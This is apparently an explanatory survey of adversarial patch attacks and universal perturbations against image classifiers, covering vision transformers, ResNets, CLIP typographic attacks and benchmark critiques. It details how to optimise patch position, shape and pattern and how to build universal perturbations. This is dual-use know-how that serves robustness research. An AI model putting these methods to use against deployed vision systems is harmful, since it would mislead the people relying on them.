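If the keys of 197 tokens all match a query equally well, each token gets a weight of 0.5%. If a patch then raises its own key's match score by 8, its weight becomes e^8 / (e^8 + 196), or 94%, and the other 196 tokens share the remaining 6%. In the pooling example, the patch added evidence but did not reduce the weight of the other cells.

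One key can match many queries strongly at once. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is easy when the queries form one cluster and the keys form another, far away. Suppose all queries are close to (2, 0) and all keys have a first coordinate near −1. Without the division by √d, every match is about −2. If the patch moves its key to (3, 0), that key's match with every query rises to about 6. Its lead over the other keys is then about 8, as in the example.

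In a controlled calculation with random inputs, Lovisotto and colleagues found that such a takeover needs a smaller change to the token when the query and key weights are large, the keys have many dimensions and the average input is far from zero. Trained transformers tend to meet these conditions. In the first layer of one DeiT, the combined query and key weights could stretch an input by a factor of up to 175, compared with 0.8 before training.

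Several findings support the claim that attention lets a small patch outweigh the rest of the image. Maps of DeiT's attention show it shifting towards an adversarial square but away from a naturally corrupted one. Gradient maps also support the claim, but less strongly. A 16×16 patch on DeiT-small had only 2.0% of the total gradient towards the true class, though this was about four times its share of the area. On ResNet50, the patch had 0.4%.

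Maps only show that attention and errors occur together. Changing the attention is a better test of whether it causes the errors. Gu and colleagues did this by dividing all the matches by a temperature T greater than 1 before computing the weights. In the example with a lead of 8, T = 2 cuts the patch's weight from 94% to 22%. This smoothing made the transformers more robust at several temperatures and rarely lowered clean accuracy. The paper reports these results only in a chart. An attacker who could raise the lead to 16 would also bring the patch's weight back to 94% at T = 2.

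They also tested networks with other designs. Mixer, which divides images into squares like a vision transformer but has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to ResNet50's. Swin, which has local attention windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. The attention explanation predicts both results. But these networks also differ from DeiT in other ways, and the CIFAR-10 experiment shows that a small difference can have a large effect.

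### Attacks aimed at attention

If attention is the weak point, an attack aimed directly at it should be stronger. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that ordinary attacks mostly fail to exploit it. When one token already has nearly all or nearly none of the weight, a small change in the match hardly alters the weight, so the gradient is tiny. A change in a token can affect a layer's output through the attention weights or through the values. In the transformers they measured, the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller, so an ordinary attack works mainly through the values.

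The remedy adds a term to the attacker's score that rewards a good match between the patch's key and the queries. This match is measured before the exponentials flatten the gradient. The best version uses only the class token's query. The tests used a 16×16 patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images and 250 gradient steps. The table gives robust accuracy. "Momentum" means that each step also follows the direction of earlier ones.

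| Network and image size | Clean | Ordinary attack | With momentum | Momentum and attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 224×224 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B, 224×224 | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384×384 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, 224×224 | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384×384 | 82.0% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

On the larger images, the patch covers only 0.17% of the area. The attention term helps against ViT-B but makes little difference against DeiT-B, where momentum accounts for most of the improvement. An ordinary attack with a better optimiser evidently finds much of the weakness without the attention term. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with ResNet50 is somewhat unfair, because a patch in the centre could do more harm to a convolutional network.

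*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar attack that places the patch on the square receiving the most attention in the fifth layer and adds a reward for increasing that attention. On 2,500 validation images, DeiT-B's robust accuracy was 24.8% with the patch on a random square, 22.1% with it on the most-attended square, and 19.0% with the reward added. Both reductions are small compared with the drop caused by a patch on one random square.

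They also found, more importantly, that the ranking of the architectures depends on how much the attacker may change within the square. The table gives robust accuracy against attacks confined to one square.

| Limit within the square | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels equal to 0.05% of the image | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| Pixels equal to 0.3% of the image | 26.8% | 30.7% |
| Pixels equal to 0.4% of the image | 16.6% | 26.5% |
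| All pixels, by at most 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| All pixels, by at most 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| All pixels, by at most 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| All pixels, no limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |

In Fu and colleagues' tests, the transformer did better when the change was sparse or faint and worse when it was dense and strong. That fits the attention explanation, since a weak change may not move a key far enough to attract the queries. But Gu and colleagues found the opposite ranking for faint patches: at a limit of 8/255, one square fooled their DeiT-small on 4.1% of images and their ResNet50 on 2.9%. Fu and colleagues used the official pretrained networks, which were trained with different recipes, and chose the square separately for each image. DeiT's advantage under weak attacks may therefore come partly from its training, but both papers found it at a disadvantage under strong attacks.

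Brown and colleagues expected that in a network that locates several objects, a toaster patch would be detected as a toaster and would not affect the rest of the image. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked DETR, a detector that applies attention through a transformer on top of a ResNet, using a 64×64 patch that covered less than 0.64% of the image. On 100 images, the mean average precision of the version with the deepest ResNet, a standard score for finding and naming objects, fell from 54.4 to 2.1. The test left out detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the patch was suppressing objects elsewhere. Lovisotto and colleagues had optimised the patch to do this, and a plain toaster patch might still behave as predicted.

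Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly builds on the attention account. *PatchGuard* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that spreading attention over more tokens makes a layer harder to attack. In its test on brain scans, a transformer was less vulnerable on images where its attention was more spread out, both with and without adversarial training. This result is a correlation, and it comes from anomaly detection rather than object classification. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that tokens overlapping a patch have different statistical properties from the rest. Transforming enough of the unusual tokens to cover at least half the patch restored accuracy to within 2–3% of the clean level, which suggests that a few tokens account for most of the harm.

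*Detect and Suppress* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activations into simpler features, to find a feature associated with the presence of a patch. The models studied control robots, so it is not yet known whether ordinary image classifiers have a similar feature.

### Patches that carry a meaning

Some patches work through features that people can also recognise, such as the fur and eyes in Karmon and colleagues' universal patches. Gu and colleagues found that whether such features appear depends more on the attack than on the network. Targeted patches made for one image and one position contained no recognisable object, whether the network was ResNet or DeiT. When they varied the image and position during optimisation, parts of the target object appeared in the patches for both networks. Averaging over many placements probably favours features that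 the network already uses to recognise the target in photographs.

Written text is an extreme case, because a word can stand for an object without resembling it. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with text from the internet. It classifies an image by comparing it with a list of written labels and picking the closest. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that writing the wrong word on a picture can be enough to change CLIP's answer. For a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times, CLIP assigned 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat".

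OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* traces typographic attacks, in which text added to an image changes the model's prediction, to neurons that respond to the same idea in different forms. One neuron in CLIP responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Activating it with dollar signs made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten words often fooled the model too, so an attacker needs only pen and paper, not gradients or queries.

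It is debatable whether "iPod" for a meerkat with that word on it is a mistake in the same sense as "toaster" for a cat with a coloured square. The word is in the picture, and captions on the internet often repeat the text in an image. A list that offers only "meerkat" and "iPod" also has no option for "a meerkat with the word iPod on it". Still, someone who uses CLIP to sort photographs of objects gets the wrong label.

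*Dyslexify* (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that recognize written words. It pasted a wrong class name at a random place in each image and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal values as input, to identify the added word. At the last layer, the probes did so with more than 99% accuracy in every CLIP model tested. The attention layers consistently raised the probes' accuracy, which suggests that these layers bring information about the word into the class token.

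A probe shows that the information is present, but not that it causes the wrong label. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) criticizes earlier research on similar grounds. Some studies separated reading from object recognition without finding the units responsible, and others steered CLIP through internal features without identifying which attention heads caused the reading. (A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer.) *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also describes the separate roles of attention heads as underexplored.

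Interventions give more direct evidence. Vision transformers often develop a few tokens with very large values at seemingly random places in the image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces these tokens to a small set of neurons and shows how to move them. In a typographic attack, a word written in the image leads the model to predict the wrong label. Moving the large-valued tokens onto the word masks the local information there, and this improved robustness to these attacks by 43%, so the wrong label depends at least partly on information from the tokens under the word.

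## How position, size and shape change the fooling rate

In August 2025, Kimhi and colleagues released PatchMap, a benchmark that keeps a patch's pattern fixed and varies its position. They pasted universal patches made by Pintor and colleagues onto ImageNet validation images at every second pixel across and down. At each position, they recorded the label that a standard ResNet-50 gave and its probability. They tested the patches at their original size of 50×50 pixels and at 25×25 and 10×10. A 50×50 patch has 7,744 possible positions on this grid, and a 10×10 patch has 11,664.

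### Rates across positions

PatchMap's main measures all leave out images that the network misclassifies without a patch:

- The rate per position is the share of images that the patch fools at one given position.
- The best-position rate is the share of images that it fools at one or more positions.
- The share of positions that fool is calculated for each image. Kimhi and colleagues then report how many images exceed a given share.

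Here is an invented example with four images and four positions:

| | A | B | C | D | Share of positions that fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | fooled | – | – | – | 25% |
| Image 2 | fooled | fooled | – | – | 50% |
| Image 3 | – | – | fooled | – | 25% |
| Image 4 | – | – | – | – | 0% |
| Rate per position | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | |

A patch placed at random fools the classifier 25% of the time, and a patch always placed at position A fools it 50% of the time. Choosing the best position for each image raises the rate to 75%, because three of the four images have at least one position that works. Only one of the four images is vulnerable at more than a quarter of its positions.

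On ResNet-50, two of the patches gave these results:

| Patch size | Share of the image | "Plate", random position | "Plate", best position | "Guitar", random position | "Guitar", best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50×50 | 5.0% | 39% | 84% | 32% | 94% |
| 25×25 | 1.2% | 19% | 79% | 19% | 82% |
| 10×10 | 0.2% | – | 69% | – | 71% |

At full size, the plate patch is more effective when its position is left to chance, and the guitar patch is more effective when the attacker can choose the best position for each image. If an image counts as fooled only when the patch works at a minimum share of positions, the guitar patch fools more images for minimums up to about 40%, and the plate patch fools more above that.

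### Thousands of chances per image

The best-position rate is a very easy test for the attacker. If a 10×10 patch had a 1 in 10,000 chance of working at each of 11,664 positions, and the positions were independent, it would still succeed somewhere on 1 − 0.9999^11,664 = 69% of images. In practice, neighbouring positions usually give the same result, so the true rate per position is probably much higher. But a best-position rate of 69% could come from a patch that almost never works or from one that works nearly everywhere on most images.

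A search this long can make even blank shapes effective. In PatchAttack, Yang and colleagues reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to zero by searching for the best positions and proportions for three plain grey rectangles per image. The comparison is loose because they used three shapes rather than one, and the rectangles covered 6.6% of the image on average, somewhat more than a 50×50 patch. Still, PatchMap did not test a grey square at the same positions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 84% is due to the plate pattern.

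PatchMap also covers only a small fraction of its full grid, which has 19 billion placements across ten patches, three sizes and 50,000 images. Kimhi and colleagues ran between 110 and 150 million; the figure varies within the paper. They say they skipped placements that would fall outside the image, but that removes only about a fifth. The best-position rates for the two patches can therefore come from at most about 2,500 images. The sampling error is still only about 2 percentage points, so the table is limited more by covering only two patches and one network.

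### Placing the patch on the object

Kimhi and colleagues also tried to find good positions without querying the attacked network. They used DeepLab-v3+, a segmentation network, which estimates for every pixel whether it belongs to the background or to an object. For each possible position, they added up the object probabilities of the pixels under the patch, then chose the position with the highest total. The clean-correct success rates for the 50×50 plate patch were:

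| Network | Random position | Fixed position | On the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 46% | 63% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 35% | 43% |

The paper reports an average gain over random placement of 8 points for the four normally trained networks, but the average calculated from these figures is 6.5. The gain over fixed placement is larger, at 13 points, but fixed placement is a weak baseline because it did worse than random placement in almost every test, even though it is supposed to be the best of four preset offsets from the centre.

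Adversarial training made little difference against the large plate patch. It helped more against a "typewriter keyboard" patch of the same size. That patch fooled the adversarially trained network on 21% of images when placed at random positions and 26% when placed on the object, compared with 33% and 37% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Each rate covers only the images that the network classifies correctly without the patch. The adversarially trained network classifies fewer images correctly, and those are probably the easier ones, so the comparison may overstate how much adversarial training helps.

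The missing control matters most here, because a patch placed on the object also hides it. If a grey square fooled ResNet-50 on 5% of images at random positions and 12% on the object, its gain would be 7 points, the same as the plate patch's, and the adversarial pattern would have contributed nothing to the benefit of better placement. Position in the frame could also contribute to the gain. Objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre, where Gu and colleagues found ResNet18 easiest to fool, so a patch that always sat in the centre might fool the classifier as often as one placed by segmentation.

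*InfraPatch* (2026), a study of attacks on vision-language models for infrared images, includes controls that PatchMap lacks. It compares the full attack against an optimised patch at a random position, a random grey pattern of the same area, and an unoptimised patch of the same area in the centre.

### Shrinking a patch or making a smaller one

Kimhi and colleagues describe PatchMap's smallest patches, which measure 10×10 pixels, as covering barely 2% of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%. A patch covering 2% would measure about 32×32 pixels.

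On ResNet-18, the plate patch's success rate at random positions fell from 57% at 50×50 to 22% at 25×25 and 18% at 10×10. When the patch was placed on the object, the rate fell from 63% to 29% and then 27%. The drops from 25×25 to 10×10 are surprisingly small, since the smaller patch has less than a sixth of the area.

These results are hard to attribute to size alone, because shrinking a patch also changes its pattern. Shrinking it from 50×50 to 10×10 pixels merges each block of 25 pixels into one, so fine black and white stripes become grey. For a fair comparison, the attacker has to make a new patch at each size.

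In *Shape Matters* (2022), Chen, Li and colleagues tested adversarial patches on ResNet-152, using 1,000 ImageNet images that it classified correctly. For each image, they optimized a separate patch over 100 gradient steps, at a random position that stayed fixed during the attack. They also tested plain white patches and patches whose outline the attack could change. Patch sizes are approximate, and any wrong label counts as a success.

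| Patch size | White square | White, free outline | Optimised square | Optimised, free outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.8% | 44.3% | 52.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 71.0% | 78.8% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 18.4% | 89.5% | 93.1% |
| 3% | 1.3% | 23.6% | 96.5% | 97.9% |

Almost none of the optimised square's success at a single random position comes from covering pixels. The fooling rate depends heavily on size below 2% and much less above it. Targeted attacks need larger squares. With the network's lowest-ranked label as the target, optimised squares succeeded on 5.3% of images at a size of 1%, 41.1% at 3%, 68.8% at 5% and 87.3% at 7%.

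The white-square results also make PatchMap's 18% fooling rate for a 10×10 patch on ResNet-18 look oddly high. A white square with more than twice that area fooled ResNet-152 on 0.5% of images and the smaller MobileNet V2 on 1.4%. The shrunken plate patch may keep more of its adversarial effect than expected, ResNet-18 may be unusually fragile, or the test may contain an error. Testing a blank 10×10 square on the same images would help distinguish between these explanations.

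### What a free outline adds

Changing a patch's outline by gradient steps is difficult because a pixel is either inside or outside, which gives no slope to follow. Chen and colleagues described the outline by a centre and a set of rays of adjustable length, joined at their ends to form a polygon. They then replaced the hard edge with a very steep slope:

mask value = (tanh(−100 × (x − 1)) + 1) / 2

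Here x is the pixel's distance from the centre divided by the distance to the outline in the same direction. A pixel at x = 0.97 gets a mask value of 0.998, one on the outline gets 0.5, and one at x = 1.03 gets 0.002. This gradual edge lets the attack compute how lengthening a ray would affect the network's error. A penalty applies if the patch exceeds its area limit. Late in the attack, Chen and colleagues make the edge sharp again and adjust the colours to fit it.

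A white patch with a free outline fooled the network on 23.6% of images at the largest size, compared with 1.3% for a white square. Most of this effect must come from the jagged edge, because filling in its hollows lowered the fooling rate to 5.0%, even though the patch then covered 5.7% of the image instead of 2.4%.

Letting the attacker choose the patch's outline adds much less when they can also choose its colours. It raised the fooling rate by about 8 percentage points at a patch size of 0.5%, and by 1.4 points at 3%, where a square patch already fooled the classifier on almost every image. An irregular shape is not an advantage in itself. *BadPatch* (2024) reports that patches of random noise worked better as squares than as irregular shapes of the same size.

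### Moving the patch while its pattern changes

PatchMap moves a finished patch, but an attacker can also adjust the position while computing the pattern. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) tried moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right after each gradient step on its colours. They kept the move that raised the network's error most, or left the patch in place if no move raised it. This takes five forward passes per step instead of one.

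One study tested 8×8 patches on 32×32 images, covering 6.25% of the area, and kept the central 10×10 pixels free. On German traffic signs, an ordinary ResNet-20 misclassified 2.7% of clean images. Under attack, its error was 12.5% with the patch at a fixed place near the top left corner, 95.4% with random positions and 98.8% with optimised positions. On CIFAR-10, the error was at least 99.9% in all three cases, so position made no measurable difference.

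The jump from 12.5% to 95.4% doesn't prove that the corner is a bad place for a patch, because the test counted an image as fooled if any of 33 restarts succeeded. With random positions, each restart tried a new place, so the attack was already searching over positions. If each restart had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the 33 would succeed on 97% of images. Moving the patch step by step added only 3.4 points.

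Position had a clearer effect on networks that Rao and colleagues trained on attacked images. A network trained with patches in one fixed place had an error of 3.0% on traffic signs when the patch was in that place, but 85.6% when it could be placed elsewhere. A network trained with patches in optimised positions had an error of 10.6% against patches positioned the same way.

In *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) used face recognition to demonstrate a weakness of alternating between optimising a patch's position and its pattern. Patches optimised near an eye came to resemble an eye, and those near an eyebrow came to resemble an eyebrow. When they moved a finished patch over the allowed parts of the face, it worked only close to its original position. This is a milder form of the sensitivity that Karmon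 and colleagues found with a one-pixel shift. Once the pattern has adapted to its surroundings, small moves usually make the patch less effective, so the search can miss a much better position further away.

Wei and colleagues chose the patch's position and pattern together. Their method uses reinforcement learning to select the position, the step size and the weight given to each of several surrogate networks, then computes the pattern from the surrogates' gradients. The attacker searches for only a few numbers instead of thousands of colour values. In the best case, the method succeeded 96.65% of the time with an average of 11 queries to the attacked system.

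### IMPACT and the freedom to use several pieces

IMPACT, which Yang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, searches for the number, shape, position and content of patches using only the network's scores. The search space is enormous. On a 224×224 image, there are 50,176 yes-or-no choices about which pixels to cover, besides up to 150,528 colour values. IMPACT therefore starts with an encoding that describes the patches with far fewer numbers, and then works in two phases:

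1. Differential evolution, the method behind the one-pixel attack, chooses the covered area and its content together. A separate procedure merges scattered regions into contiguous, irregular patches that an attacker could make as stickers.
2. An evolution strategy, which tries random variations of the current solution and favours the better ones, then refines the content.

This order suits the problem that Wei and colleagues identified, because the search settles the position while the pattern can still change freely.

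Yang and colleagues report that IMPACT significantly outperformed several earlier attacks. According to Gupta and colleagues, the IMPACT tests included Patch-RS, the single-square attack, which already optimises its position. Any advantage over Patch-RS must therefore come from the irregular outlines, the use of several pieces or a better search, but comparing whole attacks cannot show how much each contributes.

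PatchAttack shows more clearly how adding pieces affects an attack. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, up to eight textured squares, each 2% of the image, fooled the classifier as often as up to four squares of 4% each, but covered an average of 3.1% of the image instead of 5.1%. In targeted attacks, reducing the size of each piece from 10% to 2% halved the total area covered, to 7.8%, but raised the number of queries from 3,747 to 15,728 and lowered the target success rate from 100% to 97.6%.

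Free choice of colour was worth less than texture, since it reduced the area that plain rectangles needed only from 6.6% to 5.4%.

In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), optimising only the patch's shape gave a success rate of 73.3% against the object detector YOLOv3, and optimising shape and position together gave 83.3%.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) also lets the size vary. The attack chooses position and pattern together and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. Size is therefore a result to report for each image, along with the number of queries, rather than a setting the tester fixes in advance.

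## Fooling ratios of VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet under universal perturbations

Unlike patches, universal perturbations cover the whole image and change each pixel only slightly. In their 2016 paper on these perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the fooling ratio (the share of images whose label changes) and the standard comparison of VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet.

### Building one pattern for many images

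Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each pattern from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class. The pattern starts at zero, and the algorithm takes the images one at a time:

1. Add the current pattern to the image. If the network's label has already changed, skip the image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest further change that pushes the image over a decision boundary, the border between images that get one label and images that get another.
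3. Add that change to the pattern.
4. Project the pattern back to the size limit. If the limit is 10 grey levels out of 255, this means cutting any value above 10 to 10 and raising any value below −10 to −10.

After each pass through the images, the algorithm measures the fooling ratio and stops if it has reached the wanted level.

An invented example has three images of two pixels each, so the pattern is a pair of numbers (a, b). Each number must be in the range from -3 to 3, and the attacker wants to fool at least 60% of the images.

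| Image | Its label changes when | Pattern before | Smallest push | Sum | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a is at least 2 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | a + b is at least 4 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | b is at least 4 | (3, 1) | (0, 3) | (3, 4) | (3, 3) |

The smallest push runs at right angles to the boundary, so the push for the second image changes both numbers equally. The third image keeps its label because changing it would require b to reach 4, which is over the limit. The pattern (3, 3) fools two images out of three, or 67%, and the algorithm stops. With a goal of 80%, it would keep running without reaching it. In real runs, a push for one image can also undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm makes several passes.

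The order of the images affects the resulting perturbation, so a network has many universal perturbations. Five orders gave five different patterns for GoogLeNet, and the cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions.

### The 2016 comparison

The table gives fooling ratios on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with each pattern tested on the network it was made for. CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet) and VGG-F are small early networks. The last column comes from *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), which tested random noise with the same limit of 10 levels.

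| Network | At most 10 levels per value | Total length at most 2,000 | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% | 12.9% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% | 12.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% | 8.6% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% | 8.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 9.0% |

The noise figures are close to the 8–10% that Gupta and colleagues found, so nearly all of the effect comes from the pattern's structure.

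The middle column limits the pattern's length, meaning the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. For a 224×224 colour image, a length of 2,000 is about 5 levels per value. Changing the kind of limit changes the ranking. VGG-16 is harder to fool than ResNet-152 in the first column, but it is the easiest of all six in the middle column. Oddly, a pattern with about half the average strength fools VGG-16 more often. A length limit lets a few values go above 10, but the search under the first limit may also have missed better patterns.

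Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tried each pattern, at the limit of 10 levels, on the other networks:

| Pattern made for | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
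| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

VGG-19's pattern fools every other network on more than 53% of images. Averaged over the five other networks, the VGG-16 and VGG-19 patterns have fooling rates of 61–62%, while the rest have rates of 43–50%. Transfer between two networks can be stronger in one direction than the other. VGG-16's pattern fools GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images, but GoogLeNet's pattern fools VGG-16 on only 39.2%.

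### Dominant labels

The algorithm accepts any wrong label, but the wrong labels are very unevenly distributed. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received after the perturbation was added. The arrows formed separate groups, and nearly all the arrows in each group pointed to the same label. The researchers called these labels dominant and guessed that they occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from almost any image.

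Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, measured the effect with a stronger attack. Their method looks at an image's features, the values in the last layer before the logits, and changes the pattern so that the features of the perturbed image point away from those of the clean one. It minimises the cosine similarity

similarity = (h · h') / (|h| × |h'|)

where h and h' are the clean and perturbed features. The method needs no labels and names no target. Even so, VGG-16 gave a single label to 93% of the perturbed images. The share was 86% on ResNet-152, 82% on GoogLeNet and 51% on ResNet-50, against about 0.1% for an average class on ordinary images. In all nine networks tested, the commonest label was the one that the network gave to the pattern alone when it received the pattern as an image. For VGG-16, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, that label was "brain coral".

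The network thus seems to classify the pattern and largely ignore the photograph. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a supporting experiment in which the logits for a perturbed image correlated strongly with those for the pattern alone, but only weakly with those for the clean image.

A dominant label is also easier to target. When Ye and colleagues aimed patterns at specific classes on VGG-16, the target success rate was 94% for brain coral, the dominant label, and 73% to 84% for ten other classes.

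### Shared directions of decision boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain universal perturbations by the geometry of decision boundaries. For any image, the smallest change that flips the label points straight at the nearest boundary. If these directions were unrelated across images, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that fools a typical image. On ImageNet, such noise has a length of about 20,000, ten times what the universal perturbations needed.

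To look for shared directions, the researchers collected these arrows for many validation images on CaffeNet and scaled them all to the same length. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that best account for a set of arrows, and a small number of directions covered most of them. A random pattern of length 2,000 built from the top 100 directions fooled nearly 38% of new images, while an unrestricted random pattern of the same length fooled 10%. The universal pattern fooled about 85% at that length. Shared directions therefore explain a good part of the effect, but the attacker also gains a lot by choosing well among them.

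Gupta and colleagues found something similar on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Random patterns built from the top five directions fooled an ordinary network on 36% of images on average, compared with 1.7% for an adversarially trained network. The vectors for the adversarially trained network did not share a small set of directions, so a single pattern could not exploit them.

Retraining on universal patterns alone lowered the fooling ratio much less. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more passes through the data, adding one of ten ready-made patterns to half of the images. A new pattern made for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of validation images, down from 93.7%. After a second round, the ratio rose to 80.0%.

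Ye and colleagues offer a related explanation based on the network's internal features. Late in training, images of the same class end up with almost the same features, a phenomenon called neural collapse. A change that fools one image of the class should then fool most of the others. Consistent with this, cutting their training set from 50 images per class to one lowered the fooling ratio by less than a percentage point on all six convolutional networks. This explanation is compatible with the geometric one, since images with nearly the same features will also tend to have decision boundaries in the same directions.

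### How later attacks reversed the ranking

In the 2016 figures, ResNet-152's fooling ratio was almost six points higher than VGG-16's. Ye and colleagues found the reverse with the same limit of 10 levels, reaching 98.45% on VGG-16 and 95.59% on ResNet-152.

The current benchmark results for these networks come from *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Its method, DM-UAP, makes the network harder to fool while the perturbation is being optimized. At each step, it slightly adjusts the network's weights, then the current images, to increase the network's confidence in its labels for those images. It then updates the perturbation to fool the adjusted network on the adjusted images. The permitted adjustments grow over the course of the run, so the perturbation is optimized on easier cases first.

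The table shows white-box fooling ratios on the validation images, all with a limit of 10 levels. NAG, a 2018 attack, trains a second network to generate the patterns.

| Attack | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm, original test | 78.3% | 77.8% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| 2016 algorithm, 2025 re-run | 75.4% | 74.8% | 55.0% | 57.4% |
| NAG | 77.6% | 83.8% | 90.4% | 87.2% |
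| FG-UAP | 98.5% | 97.8% | 91.5% | 95.6% |
| DM-UAP | 98.4% | 97.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |

Each of the four networks has the lowest fooling ratio in at least one row, so which network appears most robust depends on the test.

In the second row, Zhang and colleagues ran the 2016 algorithm again, also with 10,000 training images, and the fooling rate on ResNet-152 dropped from 84.0% to 57.4%. GoogLeNet's pattern now fooled VGG-16 on 49.8% of images and VGG-16's fooled GoogLeNet on 36.2%, whereas in 2016 VGG-16's had transferred better. Likely causes are different trained weights for networks of the same name and differences between implementations. GoogLeNet's pattern also transfers better with DM-UAP, which raises the two rates to 81.5% and 57.2%.

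Fooling ratios also depend on the amount of training data. SGA, an attack from 2023, fooled ResNet-152 on 43.0% of images when trained on 500 images and on 92.9% when trained on 10,000. On VGG-16, the ratio rose only from 92.6% to 97.8%. A tester with 500 images would have seen a gap of about 50 points between the networks and might have wrongly concluded that ResNet-152 was much more robust. DM-UAP reached 83.9% on ResNet-152 with the same 500 images but required more computation. A full run on VGG-16 took 2 hours 21 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for a plain gradient method.

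The fooling ratios reported for FG-UAP may not be held-out results, because Ye and colleagues may have made and tested the patterns on the same images. They used 50,000 images, 50 per class, which is the same make-up as the validation set, and they don't make clear whether these are different images. Memorisation can hardly explain the ratios, though, since a pattern made from only 64 images still fooled VGG-16 on 97.6% of the validation set and ResNet-152 on 89.2%.

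The predictions of all four networks change on more than nine images in ten, so ranking the networks at these levels has little practical meaning. They can only be usefully compared by how much effort the attacker needs.

### Patterns from few images or none

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that an attacker needs very few images to build a universal perturbation. A small change v to the input changes a hidden layer's output by roughly J·v, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each layer output with respect to each input value. They searched for the v that makes J·v as large as possible over a batch of 64 images, expecting a large disturbance in an early layer to mislead all the later ones. With pixel changes limited to 10 levels, the fooling ratios were 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50.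 VGG-19's pattern fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, more than VGG-16's own pattern did. The best patterns came from early layers and looked like dense sets of edges, which might disturb any network that starts by detecting edges.

Data-free methods use no photographs. The first, *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017), feeds the pattern alone into the network and maximises the product of the layers' average activations. For a given total, a product is larger when its factors are balanced (5 × 5 is 25, but 1 × 9 is only 9), so the pattern has to excite every layer at once. This spurious activity overwhelms the evidence in a real image. The method fooled VGG-F on 81.6% of validation images, but GoogLeNet on 56.4% and VGG-16 on 47.1%.

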